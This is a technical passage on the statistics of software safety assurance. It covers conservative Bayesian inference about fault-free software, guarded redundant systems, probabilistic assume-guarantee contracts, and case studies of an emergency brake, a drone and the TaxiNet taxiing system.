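The result never falls below p, however large n becomes. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) gives the example of a system that will meet 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure that it will never fail, an assessor would have to either show a failure probability of about 10⁻⁵ per demand or be 90% confident that it has no faults. Unlike a failure rate, confidence in the absence of faults also carries over to a new operational profile, provided that the possible demands and the correct responses stay the same.

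A high p is still not enough. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine aircraft software that has a 90% chance of being perfect but, if it is faulty, fails on 1% of flights. Few people would want to fly with it, so assessors also need evidence about q, which can come from tests or past operation.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which describes what an assessor believes before seeing the test results, and updates it with those results. Here the assessor would need a prior covering every possible value of q, and beliefs that detailed are difficult to defend. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor needs to supply only p, and the calculation uses the prior for q that gives the worst prediction.

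Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that a controller has no faults, and it then runs for n hours without failing. How likely is it to run for another 10n hours without failing?

Let x be the chance that a faulty controller survives the first n hours. If its failure rate is constant, it survives all 11n hours with probability x¹¹. A perfect controller always survives. The probability of surviving the next 10n hours, given that the controller survived the first n, is therefore

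(0.95 + 0.05x¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05x)

The assessor doesn't know x, but can look for the value that makes this fraction smallest. At x = 0 the fraction is 1, because a faulty controller would have failed already. At x = 1 it is also 1, because the fault never causes a failure. The worst case lies in between. Setting the derivative to zero gives

209x¹⁰ + 10x¹¹ = 19

The solution is x ≈ 0.784, which makes the fraction about 0.964. The chance of another 10n hours without a failure is therefore at least 96.4%, whatever the failure rate of a faulty controller. The worst possible fault causes a failure about once every 4n hours, so it can go undetected in the test and still cause a failure later.

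If the assessor believes in a range of values for x instead of a single one, the prediction is no worse than it would be with x fixed at the average of that range. The average of x¹¹ is at least the eleventh power of the average of x, so replacing the range with its average can only lower the numerator and leaves the denominator unchanged. Strigini and Povyakalo prove this in general.

The same calculation gives the following lower bounds for other cases.

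| Prior confidence in no faults | Same period again without failure | Ten times as long | A hundred times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.8% | 59.6% | 51.6% |
| 90% | 97.4% | 92.7% | 90.5% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 96.4% | 95.3% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.1% |

By the rule quoted earlier from Bloomfield and Rushby, testing without prior confidence gives only a 9% chance of surviving ten times as long. The improvement over that figure comes mostly from the prior. An assessor who was 95% confident before the test already gave the controller at least a 95% chance of surviving any period, and the test raised this to 96.4%.

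The method can also bound the probability of failure on the next demand. With 95% prior confidence and n demands without a failure, this probability is at most about 0.019/n. The brake's controller would therefore meet its illustrative allowance of 10⁻⁶ after roughly 19,000 demands without a failure. It would need about a million if every failure probability had seemed equally plausible beforehand.

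This figure of 10⁻⁶ averages over two different possibilities. In the worst case, there is a 98% chance that the controller is perfect and a 2% chance that it fails on about one demand in 19,000. All cars with the same software would share the fault, so the manufacturer would have either no controller failures or about 50 times as many as the budget allows. A regulator might reasonably want a limit on the second outcome as well as on the average.

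A prior that looks cautious can produce a dangerously optimistic prediction. Suppose the assessor treats all values of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely if the controller is faulty. A faulty controller would then fail on half of all demands on average. It would almost certainly fail early in testing, so a short test without failures seems to rule out nearly all faults. With 95% prior confidence and 1,000 successful demands, this prior gives a one in 21,000 chance of a failure in the next 10,000 demands. The conservative bound is about one in 28. Strigini and Povyakalo also warn that the worst prior depends on the question, so an assessor can't reuse it to calculate, for example, how likely the controller is to be perfect after the test.

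A single failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo accept that this makes the argument fragile, but think it reflects what happens in practice. If a product reputed to have no design faults fails because of one, its makers usually withdraw and repair it, which creates a new product with a new prior.

### Bootstrapping from early operation

An aircraft type may need to operate for 10⁹ hours without a catastrophic failure. Even if testing could support a prediction for a period ten times as long, 10⁸ hours of testing would be needed. Bloomfield and Rushby explain how assessors can avoid testing for that long by "bootstrapping". In its first year, a new type may fly only 10⁵ hours because few aircraft are in service. With sufficient prior confidence, 10⁴ hours of testing are enough to support a prediction for that year. The first year's experience then supports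 a prediction for the second year, when more aircraft are flying, and the process repeats. If each period is ten times as long as all earlier experience combined, five periods are enough to pass 10⁹ hours.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) contends that this is the first scientific explanation of how software certification works in industries such as commercial aviation. Flight tests before certification might total only 1,000 flights, whereas Airbus A320-series aircraft had completed more than 62 million.

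According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the safety researcher Philip Koopman criticises bootstrapping when it relies only on tests and accumulating experience. A carmaker without prior confidence would have no good reason to expect a safe first year, and its customers would be part of the test. Koopman accepts the method when it starts from justified prior confidence, but points out that early users still face more risk than later ones.

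Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the risk is greater. They reply that it is ethically acceptable because the estimated risk is tolerable from the start, and successful operation then reduces the estimate. This fits the British principle of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

Their reply depends on what counts as tolerable. With 95% prior confidence and 10⁴ hours of testing, the worst-case chance of a failure in the first year of operation (10⁵ hours) is 3.6%. An assessor might say that no failure is "anticipated" in that year. But the average rate would be 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than 300 times the aircraft target of 10⁻⁹. To meet that target in the worst case over the first year, the assessor would need a prior confidence of about 99.986%.

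Bootstrapping also requires the future to resemble the past, so a car whose software changes every month may never accumulate enough experience with a single version. But Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and correcting faults significantly improves long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps operating after someone discovers a fault and some repairs are imperfect.

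### Guarding an unreliable component

Littlewood and Rushby developed their analysis with the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in mind. It had a primary and a secondary system, either of which could shut down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for a plausible claim of perfection, and had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system was much simpler and did not depend on software.

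Multiplying the failure probabilities of two such systems can underestimate how often both fail, because some demands are harder than others. When one system fails, the demand is probably a difficult one, so the other is more likely to fail as well. In an illustrative example, 1% of demands are difficult, and each system fails on a tenth of these and on no others. Each has a failure probability of 10⁻³. If they fail independently on the difficult demands, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ of all demands. Multiplying their overall failure probabilities would give 10⁻⁶, which is a hundred times too low.

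The analysis changes if one of the systems, the guard, may be perfect. Let pA be the probability that the main system fails on a demand, and pB the probability that the guard is imperfect. If the guard is perfect, the pair never fails. If it is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume that it fails whenever the main system does. The pair therefore fails only if the main system fails and the guard is imperfect:

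P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB

The two probabilities can be multiplied because the guard either contains a fault or doesn't, whatever the demand. Knowing which wouldn't help an assessor predict whether the next demand will be difficult for the main system. If the main system has a 10⁻³ probability of failing on a demand and the guard has a 10⁻² probability of being imperfect, the probability that both fail on a demand is at most 10⁻⁵.

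Even a valid proof of the guard does not make pB zero, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore use the proof as evidence when estimating pB.

### Uncertainty about both numbers

The product is valid for known values of pA and pB, but an assessor has only estimates, and the same doubt can affect both. For example, if the main system fails during testing, the assessor may wonder whether its developers misunderstood the requirements and whether the guard's developers did too.

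Suppose there is a 90% chance that everyone understood the requirements, in which case pA is 10⁻⁴ and pB is 10⁻³. Otherwise pA is 9.1 × 10⁻³ and pB is 9.1 × 10⁻². The averages are 10⁻³ and 10⁻², as before. But the average of the product is 8.3 × 10⁻⁵, about eight times the product of the averages. (These figures are illustrative.)

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by giving shared causes of failure a separate probability, C, and assuming that such a cause would defeat both systems on every demand. The bound becomes approximately

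C + PA × PB

where PA and PB are the assessor's average estimates of the two probabilities. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which brings the total in the example to 2 × 10⁻⁵. This happens to equal the illustrative allowance for the whole emergency brake.

The shared term, C, soon dominates the total. If PA and PB were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be only 10⁻⁸, but adding a C of 10⁻⁵ would still put the total slightly above 10⁻⁵. British assessors commonly reject claims below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, and guidance for the British civil nuclear industry recommends a limit of 10⁻⁵ for common causes. Littlewood and Rushby concede that the bound may be too crude for systems that need much lower failure rates, because C must cover both real shared faults and any remaining connection between the assessor's two estimates.

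Littlewood and Povyakalo describe an alternative in which assessors "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴, can be 85% confident that the pair's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. This method doesn't require the two estimates to be independent. But it sets no limit on the failure probability in the other 15% of cases, so the assessor can't enter 10⁻⁸ in a harm budget as if it were the average.

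### False alarms and shared requirements

A guard can also act when it shouldn't. At a power station this may mean an expensive shutdown, and in a car it counts against the illustrative budget of one unnecessary stop in 100,000 hours. If the guard has a 1% chance of being imperfect, and an imperfect guard brakes without cause once in 1,000 hours, the expected rate is 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵ per hour. That would leave none of the budget for the main system.

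The guard must also check the right property. In February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Of the two computers that managed the fuel, the one judged healthier was supposed to command the pumps, but a fault stopped its commands from reaching them. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning computer discarded its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed.

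Littlewood and Rushby trace the incident to a conceptual mistake about how to judge a computer's health. The mistake had spread into the requirements of several components, so a guard that checked those requirements would have missed the problem. They recommend checking claims taken directly from the assurance case, such as the minimum fuel in each tank. For the emergency brake, a guard should check the distance to the car ahead, not just whether the controller responded correctly to the distance it received. If the guard and the controller rely on the same faulty distance estimate, the failure belongs in C.

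### Faults in verified software

In his 2009 paper, Rushby ranks the ways a proof can mislead, mainly from his own experience of formal verification. Mistaken requirements seem to him to be the main source of failures in safety-critical systems generally. But he leaves them out of his estimate for a verified guard, because its requirements come directly from the safety case and a mistake there would undermine much more than the guard. Leaving them out is reasonable only if the assessor counts such mistakes elsewhere, as Littlewood and Rushby do by including them in C.

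Rushby considers incorrect translation of the requirements into logic the greatest of the remaining dangers. Researchers used software to analyse a number of specifications in the formal language Z, some from important industrial projects, and found flaws in most. Others have found flaws in Rushby's own specifications, though none invalidated the theorems he had claimed. He recommends challenging a specification by trying to prove statements that should follow from it and checking that false statements produce counterexamples.

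The next problem is incompleteness, where the proof leaves out part of the real system. Engineers may prove an algorithm correct but make a mistake when they code it by hand. A proof may also treat numbers as exact when the computer rounds them. Rushby therefore wants thorough testing on the real equipment even after a complete proof.

He is least worried about the proving software. All the major systems have had faults, but he knows of no false theorem that went undetected and came into wider use. Developers can reduce the danger by making the trusted part very small. For example, the core of the theorem prover HOL Light has about 400 lines, and a stronger version of the same prover has verified it.

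Rushby suggests that an assessor could reasonably put the probability of imperfection at about 10⁻⁴ for incorrect translation, about the same for incompleteness and at most 10⁻⁵ for the proving software. These add up to about 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, roughly twice the 10⁻⁴ he wants for the whole guard. The estimates are rough, so the discrepancy matters less than the lack of data behind them. His examples show where verified software is likely to go wrong, but not how many verified programs later failed.

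The effect of a flawed specification depends on how the engineer uses the proof. If the engineer estimates only how often the assumptions fail, the flaw invalidates the bound unless the bound includes an allowance for such mistakes. Under possible perfection, the flaw is one of the faults that the remaining 5% should cover. In a guarded system, the flaw counts towards pB if it affects only the guard, and towards C if the main system shares it.

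### Who can justify 95%?

Conservative Bayesian inference depends on the prior confidence, so someone has to justify setting it at 95% rather than 80%. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini propose asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a particular group of aviation objectives would ever fail because of the kind of flaw those objectives are meant to prevent. They also suggest examining service records to see how many such systems have never failed in this way. They acknowledge weaknesses in both approaches.

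Expert opinion may not be reliable enough. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people become good at judging probabilities when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert on safety-critical software sees comparatively few products and may never learn the true failure probability of the good ones.

A product that has never failed in service may still contain a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore suggest claiming only that earlier products had failure probabilities very close to zero. If the new product resembles them, the assessor can use this weaker claim instead of assuming perfection and still calculate a conservative prediction. Companies that keep detailed records of their own products are best placed to do this.

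The number of products needed rises quickly as the claim gets stronger. Even if service records could identify faultless products with certainty, a company would need 59 comparable products, all faultless, to show with 95% confidence that its process produces a faultless product at least 95% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that a guard has at most a 10⁻⁴ chance of being imperfect would take about 30,000 products. A claim that strong has to rest mainly on the quality of the proof and the checks on its specification. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible, but use 10⁻² in their example because nobody had experience assessing such probabilities.

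Engineers cannot reach even 95% for the brake's camera, because they cannot examine a learned component's design in enough detail. A manufacturer can measure how often the camera fails and use that figure for pA, but the guard needs a design simple enough for engineers to examine in full.

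## Combining components through their contracts

Each part of the emergency brake now has evidence: a measured bound for perception, a proof for the controller and test results for the physical brakes. But the regulator wants a claim about the whole car. Contract operators are rules for deriving a system's contract from the contracts of its parts, and each has a corresponding rule for the probabilities.

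### Refinement, composition and merging

A contract C₁ = (A₁, G₁) refines a contract C₂ = (A₂, G₂) if it is at least as strong, so that a component built to C₁ can replace one built to C₂. There are two conditions:

A₂ ⇒ A₁ and (A₁ ⇒ G₁) ⇒ (A₂ ⇒ G₂)

The first means that the new component works wherever the old one had to, and the second that it delivers at least as much there. A laser accurate to half a metre in clear air or light rain refines one accurate to a metre in clear air. A laser accurate to a centimetre that only works below 20 °C does not refine it. Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, note that refinement is preserved when components are combined. If a supplier replaces the laser with one that refines it, the contract for the whole brake stays at least as strong as before, and nobody has to re-examine the controller.

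Composition combines the contracts of two connected components. Both components have to keep their contracts, so the combined guarantee is

(A₁ ⇒ G₁) ∧ (A₂ ⇒ G₂)

where ∧ means "and". The combined assumption is less obvious, because one component often supplies what the other assumes. Narter and colleagues give it as

(A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ (A₁ ∧ ¬G₁) ∨ (A₂ ∧ ¬G₂)

where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Either both assumptions hold, or one of the components has broken its contract and the surroundings are not at fault.

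Suppose the laser guarantees accurate readings in clear air, and the controller guarantees timely braking when the readings are accurate. In clear air, either the readings are accurate, which makes the first term true, or the laser has broken its contract, which makes the second term true. Clear air is therefore the only condition the surroundings must meet. The composed contract refines "if the air is clear, the car brakes in time", which does not refer to the readings.

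Removing internal quantities like these is harder when the contracts involve time. Narter and colleagues developed procedures for doing this and tried them on a brake with three components: a supervisor that issues a speed command and a driving mode, a vehicle that follows the command, and a component that predicts the remaining clearance. Composing all three removes the command, the mode and the speed, leaving a contract that refers only to the distance to the obstacle, the traffic warnings and the predicted clearance. An exact result may not fit the format they use for contracts, so the procedures produce one that is sound but may be less precise.

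They also compute the quotient, which is the contract for a missing component, given contracts for the whole system and for one existing component. In their example, the speed in metres per second must not exceed the distance in metres minus 1, and the vehicle may exceed its commanded speed by up to 0.5 metres per second. The missing component is the supervisor, which is safe if it never commands more than the distance minus 1.5. A carmaker could give that limit to a supplier before anyone has designed the supervisor.

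The composition formula also exposes circular arguments. Two cars driving side by side might each be guaranteed to stay in its lane provided that the other does. Both could then swerve at once without either breaking its contract. Since A₁ = G₂ and A₂ = G₁, the combined assumption reduces to G₁ ∨ G₂, meaning that at least one car stays in its lane. Neither contract ensures this, so engineers have to establish it some other way.

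Conjunction and merging both combine two contracts for the same component. Suppose the laser has an accuracy contract (A₁, G₁) that assumes clear air and a timing contract (A₂, G₂) that assumes a stable power supply. Their conjunction assumes A₁ ∨ A₂ and requires each guarantee whenever its own assumption holds. If it rains while the power is stable, the readings must still arrive on time. Merging assumes A₁ ∧ A₂ and requires G₁ ∧ G₂ only when both assumptions hold, so the merged contract is simpler but requires nothing of the laser when it rains.

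### Adding up the failure probabilities

Suppose two contracts hold with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The chance that at least one of them fails is at most (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂), because this sum counts the demands on which both fail twice. It follows that

P(both hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1

This is the union bound, the same rule that applies at the OR gate of a fault tree, and it holds whether or not the failures are independent. With more than two components, engineers add all the failure probabilities. The illustrative shares for perception, control and brakes were 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.2 × 10⁻⁵, so the probability that all three contracts hold is at least 1 − 1.8 × 10⁻⁵.

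In a chain, where every component has to work, not knowing how the failures depend on each other only slightly weakens the guarantee. If two components each fail on 1% of demands, at least one fails on between 1% of demands (if they always fail together) and 2% (if they never do). Independent failures would give 1.99%. The worst-case bound becomes useless only when the sum of the components' failure probabilities is large. For 100 components that each work 99% of the time, the lower bound on the probability that they all work is zero, while independence would give 37%.

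Both probabilities have to refer to the same operational profile, so a probability estimated from gentle stops on a test track should not be added to one for emergencies.

The components' probabilities must also be probabilities of the implication from assumptions to guarantee. Replacing a contract with one it refines never lowers this probability, but it can lower the probability of the guarantee given the assumptions. For example, a camera that is wrong exactly when it snows, on 1% of demands, meets the contract "accurate in all weather" on the other 99%. That contract refines "accurate if it is snowing", but the camera is never accurate in snow. An engineer who receives conditional figures from suppliers should first multiply each conditional failure probability by the probability that the assumptions hold.

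### Why redundancy needs more information

If two sensors are redundant, meaning either one is enough, the dependence between their failures matters much more. Two sensors that each fail on one demand in 1,000 might never fail together, or might always fail together. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one demand in a million, a thousand times less often than in the worst case. Their separate contracts don't contain enough information to determine the actual rate of joint failure.

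The brake's perception system shows how much the result can depend on independence. In the earlier fault tree, the radar and the laser were each wrong on one demand in 1,000 and the camera on one in 200. With independent errors, the median was wrong on 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of demands, which is within perception's illustrative share of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Without assuming independence, we can still bound the probability of a wrong median, because it needs two wrong readings and any two of the three sensors include the radar or the laser. That probability is therefore at most 10⁻³ + 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻³, but this bound is more than 100 times the share.

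Measuring the dependence can take as much testing as measuring the pair. The probability that both of two sensors fail is

P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first fails)

If the first sensor fails on one demand in 1,000, claiming a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per demand for the pair requires the second to fail on at most 1% of the demands where the first fails. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 failures of the first sensor, with the second working each time. Collecting them takes about 300,000 demands, as many as testing the pair directly. Testers can save effort only if they can deliberately produce the demands that make the first sensor fail, for instance by driving through snow, and produce them in realistic proportions.

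### Where the theories put the probability

The union bound holds regardless of where the randomness comes from. Theories of probabilistic contracts have to specify the source, and researchers have made different parts of the contract probabilistic.

In Delahaye and Caillaud's approach, randomness comes only from a component's surroundings. The contract comes with a probability distribution for some of the inputs, such as hardware faults, while the other inputs may take any value. A component satisfies a contract "with level β" if, with a probability of at least β, the random inputs take values for which it keeps its guarantee whatever the other inputs are. Delahaye and Caillaud considered a looser definition, which would require only that the surroundings have some way of keeping the component within its guarantee, but rejected it because a reusable component should behave safely whatever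 its user asks of it.

Two components that satisfy their contracts with levels β₁ and β₂ satisfy the composed contract with level β₁ × β₂. This level is slightly better than the union bound because Delahaye and Caillaud allow composition only when the contracts share no random inputs, and treat the two sets of inputs as independent. Snow that affects both the laser and the camera is a shared input, so engineers cannot use the product rule for these two sensors.

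Delahaye and Caillaud also assign a level to refinement. In their example, two suppliers deliver components with levels α and β for a system in which a certain fault is assumed never to occur, but the engineers then learn that it can. They avoid dividing up the system again by estimating γ, the probability that the system meets the new, stronger contract given that it meets the old one. The new level is αβγ, or about 0.979 with illustrative values of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.999.

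*Probabilistic contracts for component-based design* (2012) moves the probability into the component. A contract here is a diagram of states and transitions. Some transitions have probabilities, which can represent occasional breakdowns, and others represent communication or choices with no assigned probability.

Li, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements*, put probability inside the assumptions and guarantees. The basic statement in their logic is that a condition holds at a particular time with probability at least p. A system then either satisfies the whole contract or does not. For linear systems with random disturbances, software can translate such contracts into optimisation problems, check whether one contract refines another, and compute a controller that satisfies them. One of their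 examples is electrical power distribution in an aircraft. A journal article followed in 2019, and Nuzzo (2024) cites it in a project poster that also covers verifying AI-enabled systems.

The position of the probability changes what a contract requires. "At every hour of the day, the room is comfortable with a probability of at least 80%" is a fairly weak requirement. If the hours were independent, a room could satisfy it and still be comfortable all day on only about one day in 200. "With a probability of at least 80%, the room is comfortable at every hour of the day" is much stronger. A brake needs the stronger kind of contract, because a failure at a single moment can cause a crash.

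*Verifying Refinement of Probabilistic Contracts Using Timed Automata* (Hampus and Nyberg, 2023) describes a component by a rule that gives, for every input history, a probability distribution over whole output histories. A specification is a set of permitted rules, and one specification refines another if it is a subset of the other. Assigning probabilities to whole histories suits safety requirements, which often limit the probability of an undesired event within a certain time. For example, a requirement might be that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 10,000 hours is below 0.05.

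The paper's algorithm checks refinement in a finite number of steps for contracts written as state diagrams with clocks. One such diagram describes a motor that must not overheat in its first 1,000 seconds, or again within 1,000 seconds of overheating. For simplicity, the paper composes components only in series, where the second reads exactly what the first produces.

*A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts* (Hampus and Nyberg, first published in 2024) is meant to cover sources of randomness from hardware failures and machine learning to human behaviour. It replaces the algorithm with rules of deduction, which engineers can use to derive independence, among other statements. An argument about redundant sensors can therefore include the reasons for treating them as independent. In a master's thesis, Arnholm Söderberg (2024) used probabilistic contracts to specify the parts of a redundant braking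 system for an autonomous vehicle at the truck maker Scania.

*Towards Probabilistic Contracts for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blohm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2025) also extends contracts to probabilities. Vin and colleagues regard this paper and Hampus and Nyberg's work as similar to their own ScenicProver, in which the probability is the chance that a run of the system satisfies the contract. They add that the other two mainly concern abstract theory. ScenicProver also gathers the evidence.

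### Three sources of evidence in ScenicProver

ScenicProver gives a contract a lower bound p on the probability that a run satisfies it, and a confidence c in that bound. A run is one simulated episode, drawn at random from a program that describes the road, the weather and the other vehicles. The bound can come from a test, a proof or an assumption.

For a test, the tool simulates a fixed number of runs, counts those that satisfy the contract and calculates a Clopper-Pearson bound. For a proof, it sets p to 1 if a proof checker accepts the proof and to 0 otherwise. A rejected proof therefore contributes nothing, and it does not count as evidence that the component is faulty. For an assumption, the engineer enters p and c, and the tool treats them as if a sound procedure had produced them, so a team can lay out the whole argument before it has all the evidence.

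When the tool composes, conjoins or merges two contracts, the new bound is p₁ + p₂ − 1 and the new confidence is c₁ × c₂. Refinement leaves both numbers unchanged.

Vin and colleagues multiply the confidences because they assume that all the evidence is independent, so an error in one bound doesn't make an error in another more likely. This assumption has little effect on the result. Even if the evidence is dependent, the union bound implies that both bounds are correct with a confidence of at least c₁ + c₂ − 1. For two confidences of 99.9%, that is 99.8%, compared with 99.8001% from multiplying. A flaw that affects all the tests, such as unrealistic rain in the simulator, is more serious, and neither formula allows for it.

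### The weak merge

Vin and colleagues also introduce the weak merge, which assumes A₁ ∨ A₂ and requires only G₁ ∨ G₂. Suppose one contract requires the laser to be accurate to within 1 metre in clear air and another requires it to be accurate to within 3 metres in light rain. A reading that is 2 metres off in clear air breaks the conjunction of these contracts but satisfies their weak merge. The weak merge is therefore suitable only if the next component can work with either guarantee.

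In return, engineers need evidence for the first contract only where A₁ holds, and for the second only where it does not. The bound is

p₁ × P(A₁) + p₂ × (1 − P(A₁))

If engineers have proved the first contract, p₁ is 1 and they can do all their testing in the remaining situations. They rarely know P(A₁) exactly, so in practice ScenicProver draws starting situations at random. If A₁ holds in a starting situation, it counts the run as a success without simulating it, and it simulates the others as usual.

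This saves time only if the starting situation determines whether A₁ holds. The width of the car ahead is fixed from the start, but if rain can begin halfway through a run, the tool has to simulate the run to check A₁.

### The braking study

In the braking study, the perception contract requires every distance estimate to be within 0.1 metres of the truth. The guarantees for the radar and the laser both apply in the 35% of simulated situations that have suitable weather and a car ahead at least 1.8 metres wide. The proof about the median makes testing unnecessary in those situations. Vin and colleagues also proved the controller's contract, and assumed that full braking slows the car as specified with a probability of 99% and a confidence of 99.9%.

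Two analyses ran for eight hours each, one without the sensor guarantees and one with them. The appendix contains the counts, which are shown here without the runs the tool discarded.

| | Without sensor guarantees | With sensor guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Runs simulated | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Runs counted as successes without simulation | 0 | 1,876 |
| Failures | 220 | 197 |
| Lower bound for perception | 92.55% | 95.59% |
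| Assumed bound for the actuator | 99.00% | 99.00% |
| Lower bound for the car | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The last row follows from the union bound, which gives 95.59% + 99% − 100% = 94.59%. The controller's proof has a probability of 1, and Vin and colleagues assume the speedometer is accurate, so neither lowers the result. The confidence is 0.999 × 0.999, or 99.8%.

Vin and colleagues describe the first analysis's 91.55% as the result of testing the whole system, and report that the second analysis exceeded that figure within 15 minutes. But according to the appendix, the first analysis also combined separate components, testing perception alone and adding the same proof and the same assumption about the actuator. A test of the whole car would have counted how often the gap fell to 5 metres or less, which the top-level contract forbids. Such a test might have found far fewer failures, because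 a distance error of more than 0.1 metres does not always bring the car that close.

Most of the three-point gain also seems to come from an unexplained difference in failure counts rather than from saved testing. Where the sensor guarantees did not apply, perception failed on 197 of 3,643 runs, or 5.4%. If perception never failed where the guarantees did apply, as the proof implies, the first analysis should have recorded about 128 failures. Both analyses used the same scenario file, but the first recorded 220 failures, a difference much too large to be chance. With 128 failures, its bound for the car would have been about 94.4%, only 0.2 points below the second analysis's bound.

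Vin and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The extra failures may have occurred in the situations the proof covers. If so, perception broke its contract there on about one run in 13, and some of the 1,876 runs the tool counted as successes would have failed. The two analyses may also have differed in some way the appendix does not record.

Even if it is correct, 94.59% is a weak safety claim. It allows failures on 5.41% of runs, about 2,700 times the illustrative allowance of 2 × 10⁻⁵ if each run counts as one demand. More testing would barely raise the bound, because perception succeeded on only 96.43% of the counted runs, including those that the tool did not simulate. With unlimited testing at that success rate, the bound for the car would approach 95.43%.

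Even with perfect perception, the bound for the car could not exceed 99%, because the calculation always subtracts the 1% assumed for actuator failure. Testing could easily replace this assumption with evidence at the claimed level, since 688 stops without a failure support a 99% bound with 99.9% confidence. Supporting the harm budget's share of 0.2 × 10⁻⁵ with the same confidence would take about 3.5 million stops without a failure.

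The calculation treats the radar and laser guarantees as certain. If each sensor broke its guarantee on 1% of runs, the bound would fall by up to two percentage points, to 92.59%. The advantage over the first analysis disappears once the two failure rates add up to more than about 3%.

The result also applies only to a simple simulated car. Each sensor is a short program that takes the true distance and adds an error, so the failure rates depend on the errors Vin and colleagues chose. The "camera" adds a little random noise and contains no neural network. Both cars travel at no more than 5.4 metres per second (about 19 kilometres per hour). Vin and colleagues present the study as a demonstration of the method and leave a larger industrial case to future work.

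### The drone study

In the second study, a drone flies along a wall in simulated wind. It must stay more than 1 metre from the wall and the floor, and move closer to either one when far from it. The drone has two estimates of its position, one from satellite navigation and another from a camera and motion sensors. For each surface, a filter takes the median of the two resulting distances and its own previous output, so a single bad reading has little effect.

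Vin and colleagues proved the contracts for the controllers and the filter. They assumed that both position estimates are accurate to 0.3 metres when satellite reception is good and the horizontal wind is at most 6 metres per second. They also assumed that the drone follows its commands closely enough within somewhat stricter wind limits. The 53% of simulated situations that meet all these reception and wind conditions need no tests.

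This comparison is cleaner than the one in the braking study because the baseline here tests the whole drone. In eight hours, the baseline simulated 1,752 runs without a failure, which supports a bound of 99.61% with 99.9% confidence. The analysis by contracts simulated 1,738 runs, also without a failure, and counted another 1,980 as successes based on the proof. The total of 3,718 supports a bound of 99.81%. The upper bound on the failure rate therefore falls by about half, from 0.39% to 0.19%, for the same computing time.

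This gain depends on treating the assumptions as certain. The contract for how the drone follows its commands has no failure probability, unlike the one for the car's actuator. If Vin and colleagues had assumed that this contract also holds with 99% probability, the union bound would have given 99.81 + 99 − 100 = 98.81%, which is lower than the bound from testing the whole drone. The baseline avoids this reduction because every simulated flight already includes the drone's response to its commands.

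## Combining components through a probabilistic model of their errors

When engineers combine contracts, they count every breach as a failure, even if it does no harm. But an aircraft that steers by camera may misjudge its position many times along a taxiway and still correct itself before it runs off the edge. Engineers can allow for such recoveries by specifying how often the perception system makes each kind of error. They then put these error rates into a model of the whole aircraft and calculate the probability of harm.

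The error rates come from a confusion matrix, a table that compares a component's outputs with the truth. Each row stands for a true state, each column for an output, and each cell holds the number of test cases with that state and output. Dividing a cell by its row total gives the probability of that output in that state.

The model of the whole system is a Markov chain. It moves from one state to the next with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state.

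### A worked example

Suppose an aircraft can be at the centre of a taxiway or at its edge, and a camera system reports one or the other at each step. All the figures are illustrative.

| True position | Reported "centre" | Reported "edge" | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Edge | 20 | 180 | 10% |

The controller goes straight if the report is "centre" and turns if it is "edge". At the centre, a wrong report causes a needless turn that takes the aircraft to the edge. At the edge, a correct report brings it back, and a wrong one lets it leave the taxiway for good. The probabilities of the three states therefore change at each step as follows:

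new centre = 0.95 × centre + 0.9 × edge

new edge = 0.05 × centre

new off = off + 0.1 × edge

| Steps | Centre | Edge | Off the taxiway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 95.00% | 5.00% | 0% |
| 2 | 94.75% | 4.75% | 0.50% |
| 3 | 94.29% | 4.74% | 0.98% |
| 4 | 93.84% | 4.71% | 1.45% |

Over four steps, the aircraft has a 1.45% chance of leaving the taxiway, whereas the contract "every report is correct" would fail on 18.5% of runs. The difference comes from runs in which the aircraft recovered from its errors. After 100 steps, the chance of having left the taxiway is about 38%.

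A probabilistic model checker like PRISM does this calculation for models with many thousands of states. The engineer supplies the states and transition probabilities and specifies what to compute, such as the probability of ever reaching the state "off the taxiway".

### The TaxiNet study

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre-line of a taxiway. Its neural network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to the line from a camera image. A controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must always stay within 8 metres of the line and point within 35 degrees of its direction.

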